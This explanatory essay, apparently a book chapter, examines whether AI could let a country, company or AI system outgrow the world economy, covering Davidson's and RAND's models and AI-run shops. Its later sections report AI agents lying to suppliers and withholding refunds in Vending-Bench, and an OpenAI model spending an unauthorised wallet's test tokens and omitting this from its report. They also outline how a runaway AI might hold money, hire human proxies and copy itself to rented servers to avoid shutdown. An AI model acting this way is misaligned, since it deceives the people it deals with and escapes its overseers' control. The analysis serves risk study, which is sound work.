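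He thinks the United States might reach that point by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. The United States now produces $1 for every $3 produced elsewhere, and a similar eightfold gain would make that $8 for every $3, or 73 percent of the total. The same gain would raise China's share, which he puts at a fifth of world output, to two-thirds. But Britain's rise took 400 years, and at the end of it other countries still produced more than nine-tenths of world output.

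A bloc of countries could reach a majority sooner. Davidson says that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce more than half of world output. His rounded figures add up to 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if almost any member left.

But no country makes everything it needs. Davidson gives the example of chips, which depend on specialized companies in several countries. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. He imagines a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third of its old level. A country that had 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its old level in about 19 months. The country could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or use the threat of a break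 to negotiate better terms.

Davidson is therefore not convinced by this objection, but his answer depends on the leader and the others losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader loses three-quarters of its output because it lacks ASML's machines, while the others lose half. The leader's output falls from 60 to 15 and the others' from 40 to 20, so the leader no longer has a majority.

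### Copying the leader's technology

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can buy or copy them. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting methods that already existed.

AI itself has spread this way. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it had more computing power for each answer. Davidson says the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build, and DeepSeek released R1 within months. A government that wanted to stop such copying would have to guard against spies and hackers. It would also have to stop its own companies from selling chips, robots and access to AI abroad, since customers can study whatever they buy.

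American AI companies would have a strong reason to sell their AI abroad. An advanced AI could design a new robot, but somebody would still have to build it, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson expects the AI companies to compete to work with foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. If several companies offered equally good AI, the manufacturers might keep most of the profit. In any case, the factories would be in Germany, and so would many of the robots that built the next generation of robots.

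Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. The effort would make the country poorer at first and would conflict with American support for free trade and other democracies. He suggests it might still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their existing export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He finds the second more likely.

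Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that technology would spread too slowly to matter. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and greatly speed it up. If a leader's technology advanced at 100 times the normal pace, he argued, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product. A six-month delay would then equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and whatever they copied would be obsolete. Secrets would also be safer in a laboratory run by AI systems, because there would be no staff to bribe or hire away.

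Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. He argued that if AI made it 100 times faster to design a product from scratch, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. Their main disagreement was over whether the followers would have comparable AI. Kokotajlo imagined that they would not, while Davidson expected them to buy it from competing American companies or use a slightly worse Chinese system. Davidson conceded that if the Chinese system were six months behind during such a rapid advance, German companies using it might well be too slow to catch up.

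Their disagreement comes down to how far behind followers are and how fast the leader is moving. Researchers have estimated that improvements in AI software recently doubled what developers could do with the same computing power about every six months. At that pace, the four-month delay of today's open-weight models means the leader can do 1.6 times as much as followers with the same computing power. If progress became four times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the leader could do 6.3 times as much. The spread of AI advances can therefore keep followers close today but fail to do so later, even if no one gets better at keeping secrets.

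### Breakaway groups, space and nuclear weapons

The last of Davidson's four objections is that outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy traded only with one another, they could eventually outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group.

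Davidson doubts that this would stop a determined bloc, because its members might take the risk or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He finds two other answers more persuasive. Countries that share an ideology, such as democracy, might not expect some of the group to turn against the rest, and a single country has a government that can stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson also considers a country that uses a temporary lead to claim resources nobody owns, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could have far more energy than all the others. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, their shares would not change. But a country that already had 90 percent of world output could make its lead permanent, because the others would have no comparable resources to help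 them catch up. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent could take nearly everything by moving first.

An enormous economy might not give its owner control over other countries. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably eventually develop the technology to destroy or block its rivals' nuclear weapons. That would be a military victory made possible by growth, and rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to attack first.

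### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. If it automated AI research before its rivals, it might get far enough ahead to attract most of the investment and buy most of the chips. It might also lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its competitors. With a monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's high-quality cognitive labor, but it would still need factories, machines and robots.

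To outgrow the rest of the world, a company leading in AI would have to build robots and factories that could quickly build more of themselves, and own more capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up in AI. It could not simply buy the rest of the world's productive capital, which Davidson values at about $400 trillion.

He supposes that the company has $1 trillion of such capital and nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to 2⁹ = 512 times its original value, or $512 trillion. Slower doubling leaves the company far short:

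| Time to double | Capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $22.6 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would own less than half a percent of what everyone else owned. Even the first $1 trillion would be hard to obtain, since it equals nearly 15 years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

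Davidson later decided that he had used the wrong starting point. The company might start building after a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing new chips, rather than when it first had AGI. Its AI would then be far better than AGI at designing robots, and it would have had longer to experiment. He now considers the company's success more plausible than he did, though he would still bet against it. The doubling time could also shrink as the robots improved. If it halved with every three doublings, a company could start with a doubling time of 2.4 months and still complete nine doublings in about nine months.

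Existing companies could slow the leading AI company down or demand a share of its profits. ASML, for instance, could refuse to help the leader and wait a few months for a second AI company to offer better terms. Kokotajlo suggested the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would be enough, because ASML keeps some of its knowledge offline and in its employees' heads. He also thought rebuilding ASML's factories would take many months, even with its suppliers' help.

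Governments could intervene too. Davidson expects them to have strong national security reasons to do so, since a company that could double its factories every month could also make weapons. But a company can coordinate more easily than a country. Its managers can turn down sales that would help competitors, while a government has to stop thousands of separate firms from making them.

### Whether AI removes the limits on a company's size

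Companies now stop growing partly because large organizations are hard to manage. Employees have different goals, withhold information and need supervision. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of a single AGI would avoid much of this cost, even if they all obeyed one person. A company staffed by them could profitably grow to own a much larger part of the economy than any company does today.

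This explains why companies might become larger, but not why one owner would end up with everything. If many people had equally good AI, they could all build efficient companies, or agree to use one system jointly and divide the profits. One owner would dominate only if its AI were also much better than the others'. Size may also be limited because copies of one system could all make the same mistake, and a variety of specialized systems might be more inventive.

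The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* argues that one firm could outgrow the rest without a better AI. In its scenario, everyone gets the same powerful AI and asks it to earn the highest possible return. The owners who are luckiest at first grow fastest, reinvest in the next-best industries and buy up or outspend their competitors. Because an AI can copy itself to manage each new business, growing larger doesn't make a company inefficient, and eventually only one company may remain.

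But if all the owners earn the same return after the first few lucky months, their shares of the total stay the same, as they do for economies that grow at equal rates. One owner can absorb the rest only if being larger raises its return. In the post's scenario, the surviving company also has many shareholders, some with very large stakes, so a world with one company might still have thousands of owners. A commenter on the post worried that large shareholders could influence laws, charge monopoly prices or eventually use force, until the smallest shareholders lost what they had.

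### RAND's model of economic dominance

Davidson's formula makes growth depend only on size. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organization RAND, tracks AI technology, its use and the hardware behind it separately. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. It does not require a military advantage, and he leaves open whether it would lead to one.

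His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology (Δx)** is the difference in how much a unit of labor, human or AI, can produce.
- **Deployment (Δz)** is the difference in how much AI labor each bloc uses alongside its people.
- **Hardware (Δh)** is the difference in the chips, data centers and electricity available to run AI.
- **Income (Δy)** is the difference in output per person.

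Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's amount to the follower's. It is 0 when the two are equal, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 when it has 100 times as much. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, Δy = Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear.

Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

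change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for a few months or years and then fades. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λx means the follower copies the leader's technology and catches up. At −0.14, half the gap disappears in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

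The remaining terms connect the gaps. A bloc that uses more AI learns from experience and improves its technology (β), and better technology encourages businesses to use more AI (ρ). Deployment slows when it gets ahead of the available hardware (τ). A bloc with a higher income can afford to build more hardware (μ).

### When the gaps close

If hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and deployment close when two conditions hold:

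λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

The first condition fails if the gaps reinforce themselves more strongly than copying reduces them. The second depends on how strong the forces that close the gaps are relative to the loop in which use improves technology and better technology increases use. Sytsma illustrates the difference with several invented cases. In the "scaling wall," AI progress stalls and the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel," followers also copy quickly, but the leader learns a lot from using its AI.

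| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β (learning from use) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (better technology increases use) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| λx × λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | The gaps close | The gaps widen |

Both cases meet the first condition, but the flywheel fails the second by a wide margin, so diffusion is not always enough to stop a leader, even without an intelligence explosion. With unlimited hardware, the flywheel's gaps would eventually double about once a year. These gaps are measured in logarithms, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after a year and sixteenfold after two.

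A hardware shortage slows this down a great deal. The leader can then use more AI only as fast as it can build data centers, so it has to reinvest its income first. With Sytsma's other values for the flywheel, the gaps would double about every four and a half years instead, still widening because the leader could afford to build more than the follower.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these terms, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, made investment either fast or slow, and followed each simulation for 20 years. The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percent a year faster.

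| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In another 20 to 24 percent of the simulations, the gaps would eventually close. In the rest, the leader's advantage would keep growing, but its income was only about 30 percent higher on average after 20 years.

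Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach that gap. In 80 of the other 82, the leader mainly used its higher income to build more hardware, and only two depended on the flywheel alone. Most simulations that started with a flywheel soon ran short of hardware.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about 62 percent of the simulations AI progress reinforced itself from the start. Since λz was always negative, all of those simulations failed the second condition for the gaps to close. Dominance was therefore common largely because most of the simulations assumed an intelligence explosion.

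That assumption has a large effect. Roughly 78 percent of the 2,500 or so simulations that would have had a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance, but accepted the rest of the model, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 percent of simulations instead of 51 percent.

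The top of the range for λx also has little evidence behind it. Sytsma started with an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve three to six times as fast, and used four. He then assumed that half of software progress mattered for a bloc's technology in general, and that the leader kept a quarter of its extra speed after others had copied it. This gave 0.53, which he rounded down, but different guesses would have given a very different number.

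With λx at 0.5 and the other terms ignored, the equation gives an absurd result: a 10 percent lead in technology grows in 20 years into a ratio with more than 900 digits. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size. His equations can show whether a gap starts to widen, but not how large it would become.

### Early and late intervention

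Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial," the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows the leader's research and data center construction. In "ecosystem containment," the follower persuades other countries not to use the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases.

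The table shows how often each policy prevented a simulation from reaching a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

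Even when strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most in the scenarios with an explosion, where strong denial that early succeeded about 25 percent of the time. Sytsma concludes that a follower's timing may matter more than how forcefully it acts, and that a follower who waits for proof may wait too long.

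Acting early makes sense against any process that feeds on itself, but the exact figures are less informative. The last column comes from only about 80 simulations. The poor results against an explosion also follow from the size of the policies Sytsma chose. Weak, medium and strong denial lowered λx by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Positive values of λx ranged up to 0.5, so these changes could turn only about 4, 8 and 12 percent of them negative, which is close to the success rates in the table. A policy that slowed the leader's research more might work much better.

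A follower might also be unable to carry out these policies, since it can deny the leader supplies only if it makes something the leader needs. In 2026, the United States is both the likely leader and the country that can cut China off from advanced chips.

### What the assumptions leave out

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, meaning that it can do any job a person can and that each additional AI worker is as useful as the last. This removes one of the main obstacles to rapid growth. If AI could do 95 percent of the work in building a power station but still needed electricians for the rest, a shortage of electricians would limit how many stations a country could build. The model therefore can't show whether a leader would widen its lead if AI could do most jobs but not all of them.

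In an appendix, Sytsma works out what would change if people remained necessary for some work. While a bloc uses little AI, using more of it would have less effect on output, which would weaken the loops that depend on deployment. This weakening would fade as AI took over more of the economy. He finds no general rule for whether the new assumption would make the final gap larger or smaller, and he does not rerun the simulations with it.

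Other parts of the model have a similar problem with wide ranges. Sytsma drew β and ρ, which determine whether the flywheel works, uniformly between 0 and 1 because there is no evidence about their size. He also drew each value independently, although some are probably correlated. For example, a technology that spreads quickly to followers may also be quick for their businesses to adopt. The simulations therefore show which combinations lead to dominance, but not how likely those combinations are.

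The income gap is measured per person, so the leader's share of world output also depends on its population. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. If its income per person were 100 times that of everyone else, it would produce about 81 percent of world output. Its share would reach 99 percent only if its total output were 100 times that of everyone else combined.

The model also has only two blocs, which do not trade with each other. Apart from the interventions Sytsma added, neither government changes its policy as the gap widens. Real followers could pool their chips and data, buy AI from the leader's companies, tax the leader's factories in their territory, or go to war. A leader could recruit the follower's best engineers or buy its most important companies, which the model also leaves out.

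## An AI system that gathers wealth for itself

A runaway AI might try to gather wealth for itself, as Prometheus could have done if it had escaped from the Omegas. It would need a reason to want money and ways to earn, keep and spend it.

### Why an AI might want money

Money is useful for very different goals. An AI that wanted to cure malaria could use it to buy computers and hire people, and so could an AI that wanted to prove theorems or make paper clips. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that agents with different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

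Suppose an AI has to choose between an action that leads to one fixed outcome and one that earns enough money to buy any one of nine others. If we know nothing about the AI's goal, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is a 90 percent chance that it will prefer the money. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more general results of this kind.

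The example assumes that the AI can get the money without giving anything up or taking a risk, but a system that steals may be shut down and lose all its options. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagined agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would lean toward choices that leave more options open later, but he did not find a general lean toward acquiring resources.

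The argument also assumes that the AI has a stable goal and pursues it beyond its assigned task. An AI that translates a contract and then stops has no use for savings. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that do limited tasks with limited time and resources.

Many customers want an AI that works toward one goal for months. If a company tells an AI to make as much profit as it can, the AI needs no hidden motive to seek money for the company. It would gather wealth for itself only if it acted against the company's wishes, for example by hiding income to keep itself running. Training might also give a system a lasting goal that nobody intended, though researchers disagree about how likely that is.

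### Project Vend

An AI could earn money online by writing software, doing odd jobs or trading, but the most detailed public records of AI systems in business concern small shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that the company set up with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. According to the instructions that the programmer Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

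Claudius lost money. It turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer, which was one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

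Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Both agents remained easy to fool. They were ready to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it that a colleague named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

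Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage when they tested a similar pair of agents with a starting balance of $1,000. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. An AI that people can so easily talk out of its money would have trouble accumulating wealth, especially once strangers learned that it was rich.

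### Andon Market and a Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired two sales assistants at $22 to $24 an hour.

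Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles and bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom but put them up for sale. Luna's scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days.

The shop had soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. If that meant sales, the estimate was probably too low, because rent costs about $250 a day and one assistant working eight hours costs another $184, which leaves $66 for stock and everything else. In September, an SFGate reporter found no customers there, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

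Andon Labs also gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks, when curiosity about an AI running it may have brought in many of the customers.

### Vending-Bench 2

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is the year-long test whose competitive version produced price cartels. A model starts with $500, looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks its vending machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The test ends early if the model does not pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

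A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the test measures whether a model can stick to a plan as well as whether it can bargain. The results below are averages over several runs, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model for the simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
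| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

All three models made far more than they cost to run, though the customers and their money were imaginary. The newest model, Opus 5.5, made less than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Astra made about a quarter of that. The best score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that pace would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But the human figure doesn't come from a person taking the test, and the best score may not keep rising at the same rate.

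Some of the profit came from lying. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous one had charged about 21% less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. TechRepublic reported that in July's competitive version of the test, Opus 5 paid its customers just $8.54 in refunds across six games. In a real business, suppliers could stop dealing with such a company, and customers could take it to court.

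Andon Labs also reported power-seeking behavior in three earlier Claude models but found none in Claude Opus 4.8. The earlier models' behavior served their assigned goal of a high bank balance, so it isn't evidence that they pursued money for themselves.

### Somewhere to keep the money

An AI that earned money would need somewhere to put it. US banks have to verify a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company, they generally also have to identify anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who controls it. An AI could use a stolen identity or persuade someone to open an account on its behalf, as criminals do. But the bank could freeze the money if it became suspicious, and the person named on the account could keep it.

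A cryptocurrency wallet requires no identification. Anyone who knows its private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, so a program can control a wallet directly. Companies are already building agents that hold wallets and pay for services without a person approving each payment, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*.

Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars usually check their customers' identities, and companies that issue dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. The AI would also have to keep its private key secret from whoever ran its computer, since anyone who copied the key could take the money.

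The best-known "rich" AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose creator, Andy Ayrey, held the keys to its wallet. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The chatbot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and admirers sent it tokens that were soon worth more than $1 million on paper.

### The test-network wallet

In June 2026, an OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI published its account on its Alignment Research Blog on October 15, and Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes it. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that the model was an internal research version of GPT-5.6 Sol and was still in training.

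OpenAI had asked the model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and publish programs on Sepolia, a network where developers practice using Ethereum. Sepolia's tokens have no market value, but publishing a program there requires a fee in those tokens. OpenAI had not given the model any tokens or allowed it to spend from wallets it found on its own.

After the model failed to get free tokens, it tried recovery phrases, which are lists of words that generate a wallet's private keys. Developers often use the same well-known phrases for testing. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model wrote a script to derive accounts from such phrases and checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough tokens.

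In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether using the funds was ethical, then concluded that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless. It did not mention the wallet when it reported the task complete. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on September 25, after expanding its monitoring. OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep models off the live internet in similar cases.

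The model spent the tokens to finish a task that OpenAI had given it, not to accumulate wealth. Nothing in the published account suggests that it saved any for later, although OpenAI withheld the amount. The incident does show that a model may use someone else's money to complete a task without having a long-term goal of its own.

On Ethereum's main network, the same act would have taken real money, according to Free Press Journal. However, the model's justification was partly that the tokens were worthless, so it might have behaved differently there. Thieves also watch wallets with publicly known keys, so real money rarely stays in them for long.

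### Companies and people that could act for an AI

No major legal system treats an AI as a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. An AI that controls a wallet therefore has no legal claim to the money in it and could not go to court if someone took it.

An AI system might be able to control property through a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up a US limited liability company, write rules requiring it to follow a program's decisions, and then leave the company. It would own property and have no human members. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept the arrangement.

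An AI would find it easier to recruit a person willing to act for it. People already take instructions from AI systems. The AI system Luna hired painters through the review site Yelp, directed them by phone and paid them. It did not always tell job applicants that it was AI. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company restocks vending machines for a fee when the AI agents running them ask it to.

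However, a person or company is legally responsible for each of these businesses. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease, obtained the permits and legally employs its staff. If Luna tried to keep the shop's money, Andon Labs could cancel its card. A person who secretly acted for a runaway AI could similarly cut off its access to money, and might also face prosecution for fraud or money laundering.

### Computing power

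An AI can act only while somebody's computer is running it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. OpenAI could have taken these steps even if the prototype had owned money.

To avoid being switched off, an AI would have to copy its parameters to computers outside its developer's control and pay to run there. An open-weight model would not have to steal its parameters, since anyone can download them. If the AI rented a suitable server for $20 an hour, it would cost about $175,000 a year. If it earned as much from each vending machine as GPT-6 Sol did in the simulation, it would need 13 machines to cover the rent. Paying a developer for access to a model would be much cheaper, but the developer could monitor the AI and cut it off.

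*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested many of the skills an AI would need to survive on its own. Models could rent cloud computers and copy parameters when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. The tested models are more than 18 months old, so newer ones may do better.

### Sudden theft and slow transfer

To gain a fortune quickly, an AI could try to steal it instead of earning it. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. This was the largest known cryptocurrency theft, but it amounted to only about 0.001 percent of annual world output. The FBI blamed North Korea, which can protect its hackers from arrest. Money in banks is harder to steal. In 2016, hackers tried to transfer nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York, but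 banks blocked or recovered most of it, and the thieves got away with about $81 million.

A theft large enough to affect the world economy would cause immediate and widespread alarm. Banks could freeze accounts, exchanges could close, and governments would search for the computers used in the theft.

A slow transfer of control to an AI would look like ordinary business. A company might first let the AI choose its suppliers, then set its budgets, and eventually decide what to produce. The AI would not have to steal anything or even have the goal of enriching itself. It also would not need its own bank account, legal personality, staff or computers, because the company already has them.

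### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how this could end badly in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In one version of his story, software companies sell AI tools that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do almost all of their work, including settling disputes between employees. Companies in nearly every industry then replace their managers, including chief executives, and companies that keep them fall behind.

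The automated companies increasingly trade with one another. Some mine materials, some make machines and others run computers, so together they can keep producing with little help from people. Critch calls this network the production web. Each company has an incentive to produce and grow, but none is responsible for the effects of the whole network.

At first people benefit from cheap goods, and regulators cannot easily follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

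Which company automates first doesn't matter much in this story, because if one refused, another would take its customers. Critch therefore argues that making each AI obey its own company would not be enough, because competition would still push all the companies to automate.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted this in a discussion of the post. He argued that if each AI served the people it worked for, it could warn them about the danger and help them avoid it. But a company that had been warned would still have a reason to keep up with its rivals, so its owners would also need a way to make those rivals slow down, such as a law or an agreement.

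### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar argument for the economy, culture and government. Its economic argument starts from the observation that businesses serve people largely because businesses need people. Workers can refuse to work, so employers have to offer acceptable wages and conditions. Workers spend those wages, and companies make what workers want to buy.

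If AI can do almost any job more cheaply than people can, both kinds of influence weaken. People cannot move into new jobs as they did after earlier waves of automation, because AI can do the new jobs too. Their wages fall as a share of income, and companies focus more on customers with more to spend, which may be other AI-run companies. People also lose influence inside companies, because an owner who insists on human decisions gets slower and worse decisions than competitors do.

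People could become richer and still lose influence. In an invented example, their spending starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, while AI-run companies' spending on their own expansion starts at 10 and grows by 25 percent a year.

| Year | Spending by people | Companies' spending on expansion | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 122 | 93 | 57% |
| 20 | 149 | 867 | 15% |

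After 20 years, people buy 49 percent more than they did at the start, but their choices account for only about a seventh of spending. They could later become poorer in absolute terms if companies outbid them for land and energy. How quickly this could happen depends partly on how fast factories and robots could multiply.

Companies today also invest heavily, but they expect to earn the money back by selling things to people, directly or indirectly. The example becomes worrying only if companies keep expanding without eventually serving human customers.

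### Whether human owners could stay in control

The most obvious reply is that AI-run companies would still belong to people. A retired person can live well on dividends, and if AI made companies much more profitable, the dividends would grow. Shareholders could still elect directors, who could replace an AI manager or order it to pay out profits instead of expanding. The people running Project Vend took back control after Claudius declared an employee chief executive. Few financial firms in Britain yet give their AI agents broad autonomy.

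People have a stronger incentive to overrule an AI when it is bad at its job. According to bzh.life, Luna, the AI at Andon Market, at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush, and the plan changed after a discussion with the team. If an AI made better decisions than its supervisors, correcting it would lose money on average, and shareholders might vote to stop the corrections. They would still have the right to take back control, but using it would rarely be profitable.

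Owners would also have to know when to intervene. A company that made thousands of decisions a minute would probably need another AI to check them, and that AI might miss the same problems. In Project Vend, the supervising AI, Seymour Cash, shared many blind spots with Claudius, the AI it supervised, because both ran on the same model. An independent model might notice more, but the owners would still have to trust its reports.

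Ownership would protect some people much better than others. Many people own few or no shares, and would depend on governments to tax the profits and give them an income. Shareholders depend on governments too, because courts and police enforce their rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments might become less responsive to citizens once they no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. Shareholders could then keep their formal rights while the companies gained more influence over the laws that define those rights.

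Governments would have to change a great deal for that to happen, and owners have strong reasons to resist while they still have influence. A shareholder who worries about the whole economy can also support laws that apply to every company.

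## Rules on ownership, competition and windfall profits

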